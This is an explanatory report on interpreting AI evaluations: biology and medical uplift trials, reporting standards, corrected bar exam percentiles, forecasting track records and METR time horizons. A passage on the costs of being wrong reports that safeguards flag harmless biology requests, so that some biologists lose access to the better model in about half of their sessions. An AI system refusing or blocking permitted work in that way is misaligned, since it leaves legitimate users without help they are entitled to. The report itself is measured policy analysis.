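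Wrong advice from the models was therefore part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and that the older models handled poorly written questions much worse. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from current models, but it doesn't show how much more. The 41% could also overstate how well everyone else would have done, since the people who found the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

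### Patients with a chatbot

A much larger trial found the same gap between a model's knowledge and its user's decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and whether to stay home, call an ambulance or do something in between. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any method they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses from each group.

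| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People with chatbots were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition, which the abstract understates by describing them as "no better than the control group" on both questions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

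Information was lost at several points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of them, compared with 94.9% when they had the full description. Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes, such as giving opposite advice to two people who described nearly the same dangerous symptoms.

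The models' exam scores did not predict how well people did when using them. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, covering the same medical conditions as the users' cases. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Tests that replaced the human participants with simulated patients, played by another model, didn't predict the users' failures either.

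All three models are now old. More recently, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) examined a different complaint, that a chatbot underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They object that the researchers who reported this figure made the chatbot choose a letter from A to D and kept it from asking questions. They therefore tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in that exam format and with messages written the way a patient might write them. Their objection is sound, and it means that an exam can understate a chatbot's ability as well as overstate it. But well-written test messages can't show whether real patients now mention the symptoms that matter.

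Users with some medical training can get much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The adjusted odds ratio was 7.0 (95% interval 3.8 to 14.4). The students worked on different cases from the public, so the two trials can't isolate the effect of training, but they show that a single figure for uplift is meaningless without a description of the users.

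This matters for biological risk because the laboratory trial tested only beginners. METR notes that studies of teams of experts working on new weapons would be much harder to run. A small effect on undergraduates is weak evidence about CB-2, or about what a trained biologist could do with the same model.

### What a report should say about its experts

Readers can make these distinctions only if developers publish the details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer that compares a model with people should report:

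- who the people were and how it recruited them
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's
- how it got their best performance, which includes matters such as time and resources

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and provide another comparison. It should also state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. If publishing a detail would be risky, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish its confirmation. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a test can be fully documented and still be bad.

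In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to three reports from that spring, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three predate STREAM, so the results show what developers were already disclosing, not whether they complied. Of the standard's 23 items, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave full details of elicitation or specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. Reed and colleagues had all helped write STREAM, so to limit bias, two of them graded most tests independently, and the group invited the companies to object before publication.

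OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports gave human scores for the virology test but no confidence intervals, while Google's gave intervals but no human scores. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so it showed improvement but not how close the model was to an expert. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the chart, which then showed Gemini ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

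Their chart also has a mismatch, which they disclose. On the virology test, Gemini answered the easier single-choice version, while the experts answered the version that requires identifying every correct statement, so the comparison favors the model. SecureBio's figures use the harder format for both. Gemini's lead is smaller in those figures, but it still scores 37.6% against the experts' 22.1%.

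Outside checks remain rare across AI testing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and test had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. A developer's comparison with experts may well be correct, but usually nobody else has published a measurement to check it against.

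### The costs of being wrong in each direction

McCaslin and colleagues want better reporting so that governments and outsiders can avoid both excessive and insufficient caution. Someone who takes "outperformed 94% of virologists" to mean "makes anyone a virologist" will probably be too cautious. Excessive caution mostly hurts legitimate users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its June announcement of the first Fable model, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards would sometimes flag harmless requests and pass them to a weaker model. The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

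That average can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose 1% of sessions are about biology and the safeguards interrupt half of them. Only 0.5% of all sessions are affected, but a biologist loses access to the better model in about half of their biology sessions.

Exaggerated warnings can also reduce trust. METR reports that the laboratory trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, and they were right to, given what they had expected. But someone who concludes that experts always exaggerate may ignore the next warning, which could concern a much more capable model. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

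Developers may not be cautious enough if a test is too easy to show the difference between a new model and an old one, as with the two scores of 59%, or if they treat a small trial of 2025 models as proof that 2026 models are safe. How much harm this does depends on whether they can reverse their decision. A company can tighten the safeguards later if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can't take back the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once it has published them.

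Waiting for conclusive evidence is rarely possible. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR therefore recommends running large trials about twice a year to check what the quicker tests mean, and having safeguards ready before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Those safeguards also have to work, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" getting risky information. Their analysis counted people who gave no sign of difficulty, some of whom may have had difficulty without mentioning it, but the figure is still concerning.

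A test result can justify precaution even if it is weak evidence of real-world harm, because the decision depends on the possible loss as well as on its probability. Safeguards are worth their cost when:

chance that the model is dangerous × loss the safeguards would prevent > cost of the safeguards

Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss 50 times the cost of the safeguards that would prevent it. The safeguards are worth having if the chance of danger is above 2%. A developer starts with an estimate of 1%, and the model then outperforms human experts. If that result is three times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, the odds of danger rise from 1:99 to 3:99, which is a chance of 2.9%. The developer should now add the safeguards, although the model is still 97% likely to be harmless.

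The developer in this example would be wrong to announce that its model is dangerous, but its safeguards can be justified even though nobody has shown any harm. Anthropic made a similar decision in September, when it kept strong biological safeguards on a model that it judged to be below its upper threshold.

A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide when to relax safeguards. If a careful trial with the same model then finds little uplift, and that finding is half as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1.5% and the safeguards are no longer worthwhile. A trial of an older model should change the estimate much less.

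Uplift in a laboratory also differs from added danger to the public, because a beginner who completes the tasks still needs the intention, equipment and materials to do harm. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Even a doubling would be serious for an event that could kill many people, but it is much smaller than a fivefold increase.

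## Turning an exam result into a capability forecast

Forecasters use test results to estimate how capable a model is now, how fast models are improving, and when one will reach a threshold, such as the 90th percentile of bar exam takers. Revising a result can change one of these estimates without changing another.

### What the bar exam correction does to level, rate and date

OpenAI reported scores of 213 for GPT-3.5 and 298 for GPT-4. That 85-point gain is the same whichever candidates the models are compared with, but the percentile gain fell from 80 percentile points to 60 when Martínez used first-time candidates, and it is 45 among those who passed. OpenAI's figure of 80 also doesn't match the February chart, where GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile and the gain was 88. Katz and colleagues had put GPT-3.5 below the 10th percentile, which OpenAI apparently turned into "about the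 10th".

The correction matters most for the present level. GPT-4 was 35 points short of the 333 or so needed for the 90th percentile of first-time candidates, which is 41% of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. For the date:

delay = (points still missing / points gained per step) × time per step

If each new model gained another 85 points and came out a year after the last, a model would reach the 90th percentile about five months later than the headline implied.

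This calculation assumes that each step adds the same number of points, that scores follow a bell curve up to the 90th percentile, and that Martínez's estimate of the standard deviation is right. With the smaller standard deviation of 25.7 considered earlier, the target falls to about 321 points and the delay to about a quarter of a step.

The assumption of equal gains is the weakest, because any two scores lie on a straight line and so can't show whether later gains will be equal. Two more gains of 85 points would take a model to 383 and then 468, but the exam's maximum is 400. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of either the 85 points required or whether the next 85 would require the same.

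How a scoring error affects the forecast depends on whether it applies to both models or only one. The table shows the effect if graders misjudged the essays by half a mark, or about 17 points.

| Case | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain | Points short of 333 | Share of a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as published | 213 | 298 | 85 | 35 | 41% |
| Both marked too generously | 196 | 281 | 85 | 52 | 61% |
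| Only GPT-4 marked too generously | 213 | 281 | 68 | 52 | 76% |
| Only GPT-4 marked too harshly | 213 | 315 | 102 | 18 | 18% |

If both models' scores are off by the same amount, the estimated rate of improvement is unaffected, but the current level and the forecast date are still wrong. If only the newer model's score is too high, correcting it lowers both the level and the rate. The forecast date then moves later because more improvement is needed and improvement appears slower. Contamination often causes this second kind of error, since an old exam is more likely to be in a newer model's training data.

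Percentiles distort the rate of improvement even when every score is right, because equal score gains can produce unequal percentile gains. Suppose successive models score 128, 213, 298 and 383, a gain of 85 points each time. Among first-time candidates, the percentile gains are about 2, 60 and 38 points. A plot of the percentiles would show a leap followed by a slowdown, although the scores rose by the same amount each time.

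A longer series of comparable models supports a better forecast. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its results on HumanEval, a programming test, from smaller models trained in similar ways with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups and too high for the easiest one. Usually only a developer can make such a forecast, because outsiders rarely get a family of models that differ mainly in size.

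### Questions with a human percentile in their terms

Some forecasting questions make a percentile part of the event to be predicted. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to pass a demanding conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, learn an old Atari game quickly, and reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020. It gives 600 points as the 75th percentile for 2016.

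GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics in March 2023, but that result couldn't settle even this one condition. The condition requires the system to work only from images of the exam pages, whereas OpenAI supplied images only for the questions that needed them. It also requires the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Nobody outside the developer can check that, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more.

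The choice of comparison students matters for weaker models. GPT-3.5 scored 590, which OpenAI placed at about the 70th percentile. The model might have passed or failed depending on which of the College Board's two percentile columns applied.

Between June and September 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus moved from 7 February 2027 to 16 April 2027. The expected date was therefore slipping almost as fast as time passed. Models didn't get worse that summer, so forecasters may have been waiting for someone to run the required tests rather than for a system that could pass them.

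A newer question sets a much higher bar. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the survey that includes it, conducted in April and May 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). To meet the bar, a commercial system must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

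Most occupations have no table of professionals' scores. The comparison is with performance in 2025, so settling the question in 2045 would require measurements that few people are making now. It's also unclear whether the 90th percentile means the person who is best overall or the best result on each task, which few individuals could match. A footnote in the same post describes the bar as "the top human performance", which is an even higher standard.

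FRI avoids the measurement problem by asking when more than half of its panelists will agree that such a system exists. That question has a definite answer, but the answer depends on who is on the panel and how strictly they read the definition. A forecast of panelists' votes can also be confused with the probability of an event. If forecasters expect 30% of a panel to say that progress was rapid, that doesn't mean the chance of rapid progress is 30%. Comments under FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describe how FRI reworded an earlier report that had blurred this distinction. The 2026 question avoids the error because it asks for the probability of a majority.

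The median expert gave the year 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate forecasts) gave 2047. Both years assume that the majority vote happens before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. The experts' overall chance of a vote by 2050 is therefore about 40%. Assuming a vote before 2100, they gave a 75% chance that it happens by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, their overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. Medians from different people don't combine exactly, but "AGI by 2050" is a more confident claim than the experts made.

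### Forecasters expected lower scores

In 2022, FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament, FRI's account of the first results, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
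|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the superforecasters' record is closer to one large miss than to four. It is still clear evidence that they underestimated progress. Multiplying their four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the chance of all four happening only if the outcomes were independent.

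The tournament's forecasters also overestimated some progress, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got. Over the 38 questions settled so far, individuals did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy, but didn't beat the trend rule. For a test score with a few years of history, the trend is therefore a sensible starting point, and a forecaster who departs from it should have a reason.

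Experts made a similar mistake about virology. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes FRI's survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Matching the best team is harder than matching virologists working alone.

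The same experts had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Well after o3's result, but before the results of the laboratory trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people, and their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because the people were different and the later survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, but it suggests that forecasters give a test result more weight when it is hypothetical than after it has happened.

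Those 77 people made the opposite error about practical help, which they overestimated. Virologists predicted that beginners with a model would have a success rate of 40%, and superforecasters predicted 16%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. Superforecasters were closer than experts here but further off on the AI tests, so neither group is the better guide to AI in general.

One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the 2025 results with the median forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

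| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey forecasts were too low by more than rounding error on three tests, clearly on Cybench and OSWorld and barely on RE-Bench, and too high on SWE-bench. Some of these forecasts became easier when o3's scores came out early in the survey and raised the starting points to 71.7% on SWE-bench and 24% on FrontierMath. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological and chemical risk rating to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. That change reflects OpenAI's decision about safeguards, not a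 measurement of how much anyone gained from a model.

Longer forecasts went out of date quickly. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader's comment adds that this was five problems out of 15, and that four earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them. The 95% interval for 5 out of 15 runs from 12% to 62%. The forecast was for the best score by any model on any quarterly set of problems, so a lucky result also counts. By those terms the experts' forecasts were too low, but it is less certain that models improved as much as the jump in scores suggests.

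Inflated headlines and low forecasts can coexist because they concern different quantities. The bar exam headline overstated the level GPT-4 had reached, while the tournament's forecasters underestimated how fast scores would rise. A reader who learns that the 90th percentile was really the 62nd should lower the estimate of GPT-4's level but not the expected rate of improvement, because the 85-point gain still holds. For practical effects, such as a beginner's success in a laboratory, the record gives no reason to assume that forecasts are too low.

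### Raw scores and a common scale

Forecasters can avoid choosing a comparison group by tracking raw scores. These show progress directly, but they can't rise above 100%, and scores from a revised test can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In percentage points, a one-point gain on MMLU corresponded to a 1.31-point gain on MMLU-Pro. On a log-odds scale, which stretches the ends of the range, the figure was 0.98. The new test therefore shows either faster progress or about the same progress, depending on the scale.

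Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and fitted this formula:

score = σ(slope × (model's capability − test's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when capability and difficulty match. WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, fixes the scale, with its difficulty set to 0 and its slope set to 1. GPT-4's capability is 1.60, so the formula predicts a WinoGrande score of 83%, but OpenAI had reported 87.5%. GPT-5's capability is 2.65, so its predicted score is 93%. That gain of more than one unit adds only ten points because WinoGrande is an easy test, and harder tests separate the two models much better.

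The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). To check the method, Ho and colleagues extended the trend up to September 2024, and the resulting forecast was slightly too low for the following year. They had chosen that date as a hard test because it fell just before reasoning models arrived. Their data also suggest that progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024. But when they applied the same detection method to simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

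One inflated exam result has little influence on an estimate that combines many tests, a clear advantage over a single percentile. But the scale includes no human test-takers, and Ho and colleagues concede that it isn't clear what a capability of 3 means. They suggest using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a unit. The scale also reduces each model to one number, although Claude models do better than predicted on software repairs and worse on a test with images. And splitting a test into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

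A formula converts the scale into task length to give it a human meaning. Each 0.55-unit increase multiplies task length by 7.6, which is a doubling about every four months (the main text says five). The conversion reintroduces a human baseline and its problems.

### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR calls its measure the time horizon. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), uses tasks ranging from a three-second question about which file is a shell script to hours of programming. METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve of a model's chance of success against the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

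Human time has no upper limit, so the measure avoids the ceiling of an exam. A constant error in the human times is also easy to convert into a delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)

If horizons double every five months, an error in the estimated level by a factor of 1.25 moves a forecast date by 1.6 months, and an error by a factor of 2 moves it by five months. The same error moves the date less when models improve faster.

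Errors of that size are likely. METR (2026) says that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and that engineers at the top AI companies would be faster than the people it timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that its times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the participants knew less about each task than someone who does it for their job. Both differences lengthen the human times, which makes models look better. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which has the opposite effect because hard tasks then look shorter than they are. By contrast, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which compares other fields, counts a task as longer if people often fail it.

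An error that grows with task length also changes the estimated growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a different horizon, the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon. A follow-up, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at more than 800,000 years. The estimate drops to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The success curves for the model and the people are nearly parallel, so a small change in either one moves their crossing point enormously. The estimated date for human-level performance moved much less, from early to late 2026.

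METR's revisions show that a correction can change the estimated rate of progress as well as the level. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Costa compared seven models on both versions and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that ratio, a doubling time of seven months would become 5.8 months (range 5.0 to 6.9). The bar exam correction did not affect the rate, because it did not change the gain in points.

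METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a statistical mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If time horizons double every five months, a 20% reduction equals 1.6 months of progress.

The measure is also running out of hard tasks. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at the same pace. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unlike real work and that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Horizons at an 80% success rate are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate.

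Forecasts of the 80% horizon look too low, as the exam forecasts were. In the spring 2026 survey, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. The experts' median forecast for reaching an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours, that implies a doubling roughly every two years, far slower than any recent trend.

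These measures are not independent enough to confirm one another. Of the 71 measurements in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's programme, and only seven of the 62 models had both a published time horizon and an estimate of training compute. Costa asks forecasters to state the exact target, the version of the test, the model's tools and budget, and how they would check the forecast against later data. Anyone forecasting from an exam percentile should also state the comparison group.

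### Narrowing the range for an unchecked claim

A forecast should start from a range, and each check should narrow or move it. Suppose a reader sees only that GPT-4 was at about the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and wants its percentile among first-time candidates. Depending on the unnamed group, the headline fits scores from 298 (February candidates) to 340 (people who passed). The reader then allows for possible errors:

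- contamination could have added up to 12 points
- the essay marks could be 17 points too high or too low
- another prompt could lower the multiple-choice score by 8 points or raise it by 6

| What the reader knows | Plausible score | Percentile among first-timers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the headline | 261–363 | 23rd–98th |
| The score was 298, on a February chart | 261–321 | 23rd–83rd |
| A search found no exam questions in the training data | 269–321 | 30th–83rd |
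| Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half with the same prompts | 276–316 | 37th–79th |
| Trained examiners regrade the essays blind and confirm the mark | 286–306 | 48th–70th |

The search lowers the allowance for contamination from 12 points only to 4, because text matching misses paraphrases. The 4-point figure is a judgement, and another reader might choose 8. Repeating the test with the original prompts leaves about one point of random error, but the result holds only for those prompts.

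Nobody has done the last check. The table is based on the assumption that it would confirm the original mark to within 0.2 out of 6, or about 7 points. If the examiners gave a different mark, the range would move as well as shrink. The check would still be the most useful one left, because it would cut the range from 42 percentile points to 22.

These ranges are wide because they add up the worst cases, and the errors are unlikely to all point the same way. But the ranges don't include any error in Martínez's bell curve. With the smaller standard deviation, the final range would be about the 48th to the 76th percentile.

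The same scores give a range for the date. The 90th percentile requires 333 points. From the headline alone, GPT-4 could be anywhere from 30 points above that to 72 points below it (85% of a step). After all the checks, it would be 27 to 47 points below, or roughly a third to just over half of a step. If a step took a year and the next model also gained 85 points, closing the gap would take four to seven months.
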